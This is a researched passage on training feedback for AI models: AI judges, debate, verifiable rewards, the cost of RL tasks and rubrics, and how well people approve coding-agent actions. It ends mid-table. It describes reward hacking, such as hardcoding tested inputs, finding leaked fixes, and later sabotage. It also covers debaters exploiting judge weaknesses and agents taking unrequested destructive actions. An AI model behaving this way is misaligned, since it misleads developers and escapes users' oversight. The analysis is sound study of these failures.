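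The hardest errors to find are those the judge shares with the model it trains. Suppose an AI judge has wrongly learned that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy. It rewards answers that repeat the mistake, the trained model repeats it more often, and the same judge then scores that model highly in testing. A second judge from another company may help, but it may have learned the same mistake from the same websites. If no automatic test can settle the question, someone who knows the subject has to read a sample of the answers.

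### When people's standing matters

Whether a model can replace annotators also depends on why the developer asked them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible reasons:

- **Extension.** Annotators apply the developer's own preferences to cases that the developer has no time to judge. If they get one wrong, the developer has every reason to overrule them.
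- **Evidence.** Annotators know something that the developer doesn't, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Ignoring them would be irrational, as it would be to ignore any good evidence.
- **Authority.** Annotators have a right to influence the decision because of who they are. A randomly chosen, representative group might have this right in the way that a jury or a small legislature does.

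Coyne recommends different models for different questions. The last column below applies the distinction to AI judges:

| Question | Reason for asking people | What an AI judge could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | Extension | A prediction of the developer's choice |
| Is the stated dose of a medicine correct? | Evidence about a fact | An opinion to test against known answers |
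| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | Evidence about a community | An estimate to check against a survey |
| Should the assistant say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer? | Authority | A forecast of what a representative group would decide |

When annotators serve as an extension of the developers' own judgment, replacing them with a model is fine in principle. The InstructGPT researchers said openly that they were aligning the model with their own preferences, and they screened annotators for agreement with them. A model that predicted those preferences better than the annotators did would be better at the same job. In the two evidence cases, where annotators' answers serve as evidence, the replacement model needs to be accurate, and developers can measure whether it is.

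Authority is different because it comes from the people who decide. Even if a polling company could predict an election result perfectly, we would still hold the election. Similarly, an AI judge that always predicted a representative group's choice would provide good evidence about the group but would not have the group's right to choose. Coyne does not make this argument about AI judges, but it seems to follow from the account of authority.

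One reply is that replacing annotators with a model would lose little in practice, because ordinary annotation gives the public no authority. Coyne accepts that a lone annotator has none. A group has authority only if it is representative and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions, but developers usually choose annotators for their skill or their agreement with the company. Replacing a few dozen screened contractors with a model therefore takes no decision away from the public. The argument against replacement applies mainly to projects that claim to consult the public, because that claim would be false if a model simulated the public.

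A representative group also doesn't have to label every answer. In a variation called Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chosen to be representative writes the principles, which need its authority, and a model does the repetitive work of applying them. The group would still need a way to check that the model applies the principles as intended, since GPT-5.2 set a different threshold from the crowdworkers even when given the same guidelines.

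### Helping people judge difficult work

AI models can also help the person giving feedback. Someone who can't assess a long program as a whole may be able to check one specific claim about it, for instance that line 212 deletes a file the user wanted to keep. A model can write a critique, which is a list of such claims, so that the person can check each one instead of searching for unknown faults.

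Annotators in the Skywork-Reward-V2 experiment produced more useful labels when they had AI assistants, search engines and other aids, but the result doesn't show how much the AI assistants contributed.

Critiques written by AI models can be wrong. Bai and colleagues had models critique their own answers and then rewrite them. Some of the critiques they read from their 52-billion-parameter model were reasonable, but many were inaccurate or overstated. The rewrites were still generally less harmful than the original answers. The researchers also compared rewrites made with and without a critique, using a reward model trained on human labels of harm. Critiques improved the rewrites of small models but made little difference for large ones.

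False criticism probably does less damage when a model uses it to revise an answer than when a person uses it to judge one. The model may rewrite a harmless sentence and still produce a good answer, but a person who believes in a fault that doesn't exist may reject the better of two answers. Suppose a critique lists ten suspected bugs in a program, four of them real, and each takes five minutes to check. Checking them all takes 50 minutes, which may be much quicker than finding the four real bugs unaided. A reviewer who trusts the list without checking will report six bugs that don't exist. In both cases, the reviewer may also stop looking for bugs that aren't on the list.

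Debate adds a second model with an incentive to challenge the first. The two models defend opposite answers and criticise each other's arguments, and a person decides which answer is right. The person should only need to understand the point that decides the argument.

An opponent who identifies the one doubtful step in an argument could make a judge much more accurate. A judge who assesses any one step correctly 95% of the time has only a 13% chance of getting all the steps of a 40-step argument right, if the errors are independent. With the opponent's help, the judge has to assess only the doubtful step and may do so correctly 95% of the time.

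That calculation assumes the disputed step is typical, but a debater defending a false answer would do better to dispute a sound step that looks wrong. On average, the judge misjudges two of the 40 steps, and a debater who knows which two can choose one of them every time. The 95% accuracy then no longer applies, and the judge could decide nearly every such debate wrongly. The honest debater can reply, but the method works only if explaining why a step is sound is easier than making it look unsound.

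Debate also fails when both models miss the same point, since neither will raise it. Training the debaters to win rewards whatever persuades the judge. If the judge has a consistent weakness, the models would learn to exploit it, just as they learn to flatter annotators who prefer flattering answers.

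## Automatic checks and the human work of building them

An AI judge can share the mistakes of the model it grades, but some work can be graded without one. A program can compare an arithmetic answer with the known result, or run code to check whether it passes its tests. A verifiable reward is a training score from such an automatic check. Developers can collect millions of these scores without human ratings. People still have to write most of the tasks and checks, and this work has become expensive.

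### How a model learns from automatic grades

The model makes many attempts at the same task, a grader scores each one, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the push that each attempt receives depends on how it compares with the others in its group. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) gives the formula:

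weight = (score of this attempt − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug and two of them pass. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each successful attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each failed one gets −0.58.

If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every score equals the average. All the weights are then zero and the model learns nothing from the task. When the model passes with probability p, the chance that this happens in a group of G attempts is p^G + (1 − p)^G, as *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out:

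| Chance of passing | Groups that teach nothing, 8 attempts | Groups that teach nothing, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | Almost none |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 2% or 98% | 85% | 27% |
| 0% or 100% | 100% | 100% |

This waste is common in practice. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 901 prompts through five training runs, with eight attempts each time. Even among prompts the model could learn from, all eight attempts received the same score 53% of the time.

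Task writers therefore have to aim for a fairly narrow range of difficulty. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed for Epoch AI wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that no model passes may be impossible, so one founder wanted a second annotator to solve it without seeing the answer. A developer might also drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Tasks become too easy as models improve, so people have to keep supplying harder ones.

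Harder tasks also take more computing per grade. A pass-or-fail grade gives at most one bit of information (the answer to a single yes-or-no question), and only when the model passes half the time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares this with pretraining, which offers roughly three bits for every token (a word or a piece of one). An agent may write a million tokens before it receives one bit. These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and one bit about whether a program works may be worth more than many bits about the wording of an old web page. Still, the comparison helps explain why developers care so much about the quality of each task.

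### What people still have to build

Grading answers is cheap, even when a language model does it. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run in which a model checked about 12,800 answers against written criteria for about $12, or a tenth of a cent per answer. But experts first had to write those criteria, about seven for each of 402 prompts.

Tasks for agents need more preparation because the agent needs somewhere to work. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a talk from mid-2026, Mercor's Brendan Foody divides this preparation into three parts: a world, meaning the emails, documents and spreadsheets that a real project would have produced; working copies of applications such as Salesforce or Google Workspace; and the tasks, each with its prompt and grader.

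Foody's example is a legal environment. Lawyers from large firms outlined a case based on a project they had worked on, listing the messages and files it would involve. AI models helped write those files. In one task, the agent has to search them and work out the maximum liability of an oil tanker company. A lawyer still has to know the right answer and anticipate the mistakes an agent might make.

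Programming needs less new human work, because programmers have already published many bug fixes together with tests. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how an automatic process called SWE-rebench turns these into tasks. The process started with 450,000 code changes. A model worked out how to install each project, and a change was kept only if at least one test failed before the fix and all the failing tests passed after it. This left 21,336 tasks, or about one in 21. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the same kind of source to train its V3.2 model.

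These tasks are cheap because people had already done the work for other reasons. Few professions publish their work with a test attached. An accountant's spreadsheet, for example, doesn't come with a program that can detect bad ones. Cyber defence is one exception. Foody says an attacking agent and a defending agent can largely grade each other, although people are still useful for making the setting realistic.

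### What environments and tasks cost

Barber and Denain's interviews, published in 2026, give the best public picture of prices:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| A copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| A close copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |

These are rough figures from 18 people in the industry, many of whom sell environments. The price for a website copy comes from Kourabi and Patel, who add that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. At that price, two hundred would cost about $4 million.

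A developer can use one copy of a website or app for hundreds of tasks and keep it for later models. If a $20,000 copy of a website supports 200 tasks, it adds $100 to the cost of each. A $300,000 copy of Slack would add $1,500 per task. So for simple websites, most of the money goes on the tasks themselves.

Interviewees described quality control, already hard for comparisons, as the main obstacle to producing more tasks. One founder called it "the number one bottleneck". A researcher at an AI company complained that many vendors use AI to throw together website copies so full of bugs that they are useless for training.

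Mechanize, a company that builds coding tasks for AI developers, says one engineer spends about a week on each task. The engineer writes little code by hand and mostly directs coding agents. Coming up with the idea and building a first grader is usually easy, and most of the week goes into making the grader reliable and fair. In one faulty task, the grader checked the code for a particular name that the agent had no way of knowing. In another, the instructions told the agent to push its work to the main branch. The agent pushed to the main branch of its own copy of the project, so the grader checked the wrong place and gave it zero.

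Automatic checks still require human work because a faulty grader can produce scores that look normal. A score of zero may mean that the agent failed or that the grader is faulty. Mechanize's engineers read many transcripts of failed attempts to find out which.

### Why expensive computing can justify expensive tasks

A widely quoted argument for spending more on each task comes from three people at Mechanize, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. In August 2025, they calculated how much computing a developer would soon spend on a single task:

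- The model makes 64 attempts, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1.
- Each attempt takes 500,000 tokens. The figure at the time was about 100,000, and they expected it to grow fivefold in a year.
- A million tokens cost $15, the price that customers then paid for the output of Grok 4, a leading model.

One training run therefore uses 32 million tokens on the task and costs $480. Reusing the task in five runs brings the total to $2,400. Saving a few hundred dollars on the task makes little sense if doing so wastes much of that computing.

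Whether the argument holds depends on how much better the expensive tasks are. Suppose half of all $100 tasks are faulty and teach nothing, compared with a tenth of $1,000 tasks. If a developer also spends $2,400 on computing for each task, each sound task costs $5,000 in total when it buys the cheap ones and about $3,800 when it buys the expensive ones. If computing costs only $100 per task, the cheap ones are better value, at $400 per sound task compared with about $1,200. The two options cost the same per sound task when computing costs about $1,025 per task.

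These fault rates are invented, and Erdil and colleagues don't measure how quality rises with price. A developer could also test cheap tasks before training and discard the obvious failures, which would strengthen the case for buying them. But a task that rewards wrong answers does more harm than one from which the model learns nothing, and this favours paying for careful work.

The computing cost is uncertain too:

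| Assumptions | Computing per run | Computing over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original calculation | $480 | $2,400 |
| 100,000 tokens per attempt | $96 | $480 |
| $5 per million tokens | $160 | $800 |
| 16 attempts | $120 | $600 |
| 16 attempts and $5 per million tokens | $40 | $200 |
| 2 million tokens per attempt | $1,920 | $9,600 |

The $15 price may well be too high. It includes the seller's profit, so it measures the true cost only if the developer would otherwise have sold the same computing to customers. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) instead estimates $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each. Erdil and colleagues assume 320 attempts over five runs, which is within Redwood's range of attempts. The two estimates differ almost entirely in the price per attempt, which Erdil and colleagues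 put at $7.50.

A later example falls between the two. Foody says that Mercor trained an open model, GLM 4.7, on 1,800 professional tasks with about $500,000 of computing, or $278 a task for one run. The model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. If the tasks had cost $2,000 each, the total would have been $3.6 million, about seven times the cost of the computing. Five runs on the same tasks would raise the computing cost to nearly $1,400 a task.

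Erdil and colleagues work for a company that sells carefully made tasks, so they gain if developers accept their argument. But their prediction can be checked against later prices. They expected AI companies to favour quality over quantity within about a year, and to spend "a few thousand dollars per task" on their flagship models.

The prices that Barber and Denain reported a few months later were mostly lower than that. By mid-2026, Foody was quoting $50 to $10,000, with $2,000 as an example for legal work. A task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs $1,500 before Mercor adds its margin. Mechanize's costs must be higher, because it advertises engineering salaries of $300,000 to $400,000, or about $6,000 to $8,000 a week before bonuses and equity. It has to charge several thousand dollars for a task or sell the same task to several customers.

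Developers still buy tasks in large quantities. Foody says some leading AI companies might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. At $2,000 each, that would cost one company $100 million a month. All of Mercor's customers together were paying about $170 million a month in June 2026, so most tasks bought on that scale probably cost well under $2,000. The prediction was about right for the most complex tasks and too high for ordinary ones.

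### Reward hacking

A model can sometimes satisfy a grader without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, if a test checks a function with only three inputs, a model can write code that recognises those three and returns the expected answers but doesn't work for any other input.

Hard tasks are especially vulnerable to tricks that fool the grader. If seven honest attempts fail and one trick passes, the average score is 0.125, and the GRPO formula gives the trick a weight of +2.65 and each honest attempt −0.38. The rarer the success, the harder training pushes the model towards it, and the grader can't detect that the success was a trick.

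Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently called resistance to reward hacking the most important quality in a task. One described models looking up a published solution, or reading later versions of a project to find the fix. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports similar faults in public task sets that many developers use. In SWE-Gym, the real fix was visible in the project's history, and another set had a branch with reference solutions in the agent's workspace. Some tasks had simpler faults, such as a missing problem statement.

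The team that trained Avalon-M1, a system of cooperating agents, audited the environments before training began but still merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code during the run. Some faults probably became noticeable only when the agents were good enough to exploit them, so a developer can't do all the checking in advance.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) measured how often tests accept a wrong solution. It ran the code from 873 attempts in one coding model's training data and compared each attempt's behaviour with that of the real fix. In 19.4% of the attempts, the code passed the tests but behaved differently from the real fix in a situation the task had described. A model trained on all 873 attempts would learn from about 170 wrong answers marked as right.

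Task sets vary widely in how exploitable their tests are. A single round of attacks found exploitable tests in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Pro V2, but in only 9 of 112 from DeepSWE and 2 of 62 from Terminal-Bench 4.1. Careful construction may explain part of the difference, but the rates also depend on how well the attacks suited each set.

Asking a model to repair a weak test often makes it worse. In the same audit, 61.9% of model-written repair tests rejected the correct solution. A developer can catch this automatically by running the known solution against each new test. If the task has several good solutions and the developer has only one, a person may have to decide whether the test is too strict.

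Mercor combines the two. Foody says the company collects ten attempts by the model it wants to improve, scores them, and has AI systems and people check whether the scores match what the task was meant to reward. After a person has looked at a handful of attempts, the grader scores thousands.

A missed fault in an automatic check can affect how a model behaves on other tasks. *Avalon-M1* cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that had learned reward hacks in real coding environments later behaved badly in other settings, including by sabotaging work.

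### Rubrics for work without a clean test

Unit tests can't show whether a business plan is persuasive or a medical answer is clear, so developers often have an expert write a rubric and a language model check each answer against it. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts at Surge AI write these rubrics.

The expert reads several model answers and restates what the user wants before writing any criteria. For example, a user might mention wanting to improve their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A rubric based on a literal reading of that request would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary. The expert then grades a sample answer by hand and checks that the AI grader agrees. Next, the expert edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the grader's verdict changes too. One criterion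 required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader flagged the phrase "his heart", so the expert had to specify that only deliberate, poetic repetition counted.

A second expert reviews the work, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements. Each prompt ends up with 10 to 40 criteria, and the reward is the share of them that an answer meets. If there are 30 criteria, an answer that meets 28 scores 0.93 and one that meets 15 scores 0.50. A pass-or-fail grade would give both zero, so with a rubric a model can learn something from a task it never completes.

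Mehta and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on about 900 of these tasks. On separate tasks from the same collection, it went from meeting 57.9% of the criteria to meeting 73.4%. A model about 60 times larger, without this training, scored 73.9%. The small model also improved on two outside tests of instruction following, from 28.2% to 36.6% and from 41.1% to 51.2%. These tests had their own grading procedures, so the gains are unlikely to come only from exploiting the training grader.

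The result comes from a single training run, and Surge sells this kind of data. Mehta and colleagues also didn't train the same model on cheaper, machine-written rubrics, so the experiment shows that expert rubrics work but not that experts were necessary. The expert rubrics may also have been expensive. If each took ten hours at $85 an hour, pay for the 900 tasks would have been about $765,000.

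A rubric can also leave out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this at Scale AI by training a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong AI grader. Three leading models then checked the results.

With the weak grader, the model increasingly received credit it didn't deserve. On medical questions, the three checkers unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later. Often the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. With the strong grader, the share unanimously rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

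Better grading solved only part of the problem. The three checkers preferred the model trained with the strong grader to the untrained one on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged the answers without the rubrics. The trained model's answers were more complete but also much wordier and less accurate.

One possible reason is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted material, so a model can collect most of the points by saying more. It is easy to list five facts that a good answer should contain, but impossible to list every false statement it should avoid.

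This doesn't directly contradict Surge's result, because Mahmoud and colleagues trained on rubrics generated automatically from reference answers, and all their checkers were AI models. But criteria written by doctors for a public medical test had a similar imbalance, with 76% of the weight on including things. Mehta and colleagues read pairs of answers from before and after training and found no systematic decline. A blind comparison by people who hadn't seen the rubrics would be stronger evidence.

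It is unclear how much of the writing experts could hand over to models. Mehta and colleagues cite a study that found a gap of about 27 percentage points in accuracy between human-written and model-written rubrics when the same judge applied both. Foody says a leading model might get half the criteria right when asked to describe its own mistakes, which makes the reward too noisy for training. Mehta's and Foody's companies both sell human-written rubrics. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to behave safely, found a smaller difference. On 200 training examples, rubrics from three models produced scores broadly similar to those from a version that people had revised, although the revised version was generally stricter. Safety rules may be easier to write down than the qualities of a good legal memo.

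Another approach is to learn the criteria from experts' published work. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a model proposes criteria that separate expert writing from its own, trains on them, and repeats until the criteria no longer distinguish the two. The method produced large gains on academic papers, stories and Wikipedia sections without new rubrics from experts. The learned criteria still missed part of what made the expert writing good. The method also needs a supply of good examples, and while published papers are plentiful, most companies keep their best contracts and financial models private.

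## How reliably people approve the actions of AI agents

Even a well-trained agent can do damage once it is deployed. Products that keep a human in the loop often use approval prompts, which name the action the agent is about to take and let the user allow or refuse it. This protects users only if they notice when a request is dangerous.

Approval prompts are hard to judge because they usually show a command and leave the user to work out its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 incident reports, gives the example of a request to run the Python script setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the incidents. In 80, the agent acted without individual approval for its actions. Some users choose to skip individual approval because they would otherwise have to answer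 hundreds of prompts in a session.

Nearly all the actions that agents ask users to approve are harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public interface for software developers were irreversible, and users probably wanted many of those. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a proper check takes 20 seconds. The user then spends about five and a half hours checking requests for each dangerous one. Whether that is worth the time depends on the harm prevented, which could be anything from an overwritten scratch file to the deletion of a company's customer database. A user who approves everything unread makes the right choice 999 times in 1,000, and may work for months before learning that the habit is risky. The loss of attention that follows from answering many such requests is called approval fatigue.

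### What earlier research found

Psychologists studied lapses of attention long before AI agents existed. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth showed that people watching for rare signals miss more of them the longer they watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a paper on code review, cites this work together with the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to an alarm that has repeatedly gone off for no reason.

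Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. In flight-simulator studies described in the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, professional pilots made errors around 55% of the time when the automation was wrong, even though they had the information to catch the fault. *Black Box Warning* gives examples from hospitals. In one study, clinicians accepted a machine's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In another, faulty alerts in prescribing software led doctors to make more prescribing errors overall.

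These two effects should show up differently in approval data. A decline in vigilance would make people worse at catching dangerous requests as a session goes on, while automation bias would make them miss such requests from the start.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with the company's coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

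The company compared the testers with auto mode, in which an AI classifier examines each action before it runs. The classifier tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode stopped 937, or 89%. The published figures are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
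|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or auto mode could have vetoed a command, together they would have stopped 89.6%, hardly more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. They were therefore least useful where a second check was most needed, perhaps because the commands that auto mode allowed also looked less alarming to people.

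Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. Declining vigilance could explain the drop, but testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue within a session can't be the main reason for the misses. Some of the drop may also come from differences between testers, because people who click without reading get through prompts faster and may have made up more of the group that reached 50. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor decided when the dangerous command would appear.

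If fatigue did cause the drop, asking about fewer actions could be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this with a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires. Using the experiment's figures, suppose a filter shows the user so few requests that detection stays at 17%, but lets half of all dangerous commands run without asking. The user would then stop 8.5% of dangerous commands, compared with 5% for a tired user who sees every request. Over 90% would still get through in both cases, so choosing better which requests to show can't by itself make this kind of review reliable.

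### How far the experiment can be trusted

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these results in an announcement that made auto mode the default for many customers. The announcement gives too little detail for an outsider to repeat the experiment. It doesn't list the dangerous commands or give the number of harmless ones that auto mode blocked in the same sessions. That number matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic had earlier reported that auto mode missed 17% of dangerous actions in real use and wrongly blocked 0.4% of safe ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a higher miss rate when an earlier version was tested on deliberately ambiguous requests.

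The paid testers were also not working on their own code, so they had much less reason to read a prompt than a developer who might lose a week's work. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 82% of software practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The testers may have assumed, correctly, that they were in one. However, they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The 13.6% figure is probably too low for developers working on something valuable, but nobody has measured by how much.

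More importantly, the experiment compares auto mode with people clicking through prompts during other work. It doesn't measure how well an engineer would do if given five minutes to review one command with the relevant files open. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers depend on.

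People did much better in an independent experiment with easier conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant handling email, travel and purchases. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse each of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The group blocked about 60% of these and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

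The task was easier than supervising a coding agent because the prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third called for a refusal. People took about eight seconds per action, so they did better than Anthropic's testers without long deliberation. Yan's measure also counts some approvals as failures even though people may have liked the idea. For example, 30 of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68%.

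### What users approve and refuse

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because someone who read every prompt would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were harmless. Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of them when the agent sets out what it intends to do before starting.

People may pay more attention to a plan because it appears once, is written in ordinary language, and covers decisions they have opinions about. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that effective oversight requires knowledge of what the system can do, a sufficient view of its actions, real control over it, and intervention in time. A prompt showing an obscure command gives the user control but little view of what the system is doing. A plan provides more of both, and at a point when changing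 course is still easy. But users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't show how well people would spot a dangerous one.

Many users bypass some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. The rule often covered any Python program, which is close to permitting everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A fair comparison between an automatic check and human review therefore includes people who have stopped reviewing commands as well as people who review them badly.

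In surveys, developers describe their habits more favourably than Anthropic's experiment suggests, although many admit to lapses. When Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners how they handle permission requests, nearly half said they read them carefully, a third said they skimmed them and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

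In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that those who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Careful code review may not reveal what a careless approval allowed, because an agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving any trace in the finished code.

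Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness probably doesn't cause carelessness; developers who approve freely may run into more incidents, for example. Still, the result offers little evidence that warning people is enough.

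### Harm in real sessions

Approving actions without reading them is a problem only if it lets harm through. Anthropic looked for such harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded each session on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Counting only harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

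These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk in an ordinary session. Suppose users run a million sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flag 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of those in auto mode. The percentages then imply 63 seriously harmful manual sessions and 72 in auto mode. Auto mode would have the higher rate of such sessions whenever its sessions are more than 2.6 times as likely to be flagged, but the announcement gives no flagging rates. If an attempt that auto mode blocks can also trigger a flag, more of auto mode's flagged sessions would be harmless, which would lower its percentage.

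Users also chose their own mode, and developers who work on live systems, where mistakes do more damage in either mode, may prefer to approve each step. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data, and a model did the grading. The comparison is some evidence that auto mode does not lead to more serious harm, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiment with planted commands, in which people and the classifier judged the same requests.

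### From approving to interrupting

Refusing an agent's request for approval is only one way to supervise it. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Someone who stops approving individual actions may be putting more effort into other kinds of oversight.

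In usage data from Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions on Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

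This is plausible, but the figures have other possible explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a setting they had never liked. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions are also a select group, because those who found the agent unreliable may have given up earlier.

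People interrupt agents mostly to correct or redirect their work, which is a different purpose from approvals. In the February study, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, but only 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. More interruptions are therefore good evidence that people care about the result, but weaker evidence that they would stop something dangerous. Half of all turns last under about 45 seconds, and deleting a folder can take less than a second, so even a user who is watching may see the mistake only after it has happened.

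### Reviewing the finished work

People also miss mistakes when they have time to inspect the result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent to do six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks provided, which participants had been told covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects with usable results, or 39%. When they missed a defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so asking reviewers whether they were sure would have caught few of the failures.

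The time participants spent on a task was a better indicator of whether they had fixed its hidden defect than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time went on the repair itself. Seeing an obvious failure may have briefly made participants more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its checks, and one of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failed task and the one with the hidden defect. The second figure comes from six people.

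In a small sample, seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of hidden defects and six beginners fixed 17%. If skill matters this much, people who leave most of their programming to agents could gradually become worse at supervising them. The World Economic Forum essay argues that this is already happening in professional work, but it offers no measurements.

Evidence from real projects is harder to interpret. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents on GitHub. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenth of reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Over a similar period, the same projects approved a smaller share of human-written changes, so reviewers had not become more lenient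 about everything.

Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers approved more while commenting less. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and the agents received updates during the study. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality, so they can't tell whether reviewers were letting more mistakes through.

### Teams of people and AI

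Medical studies can measure mistakes more directly, because the researchers know the right diagnosis. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists gave the correct rating:

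| Experience | When the suggestion was correct | When it was wrong |
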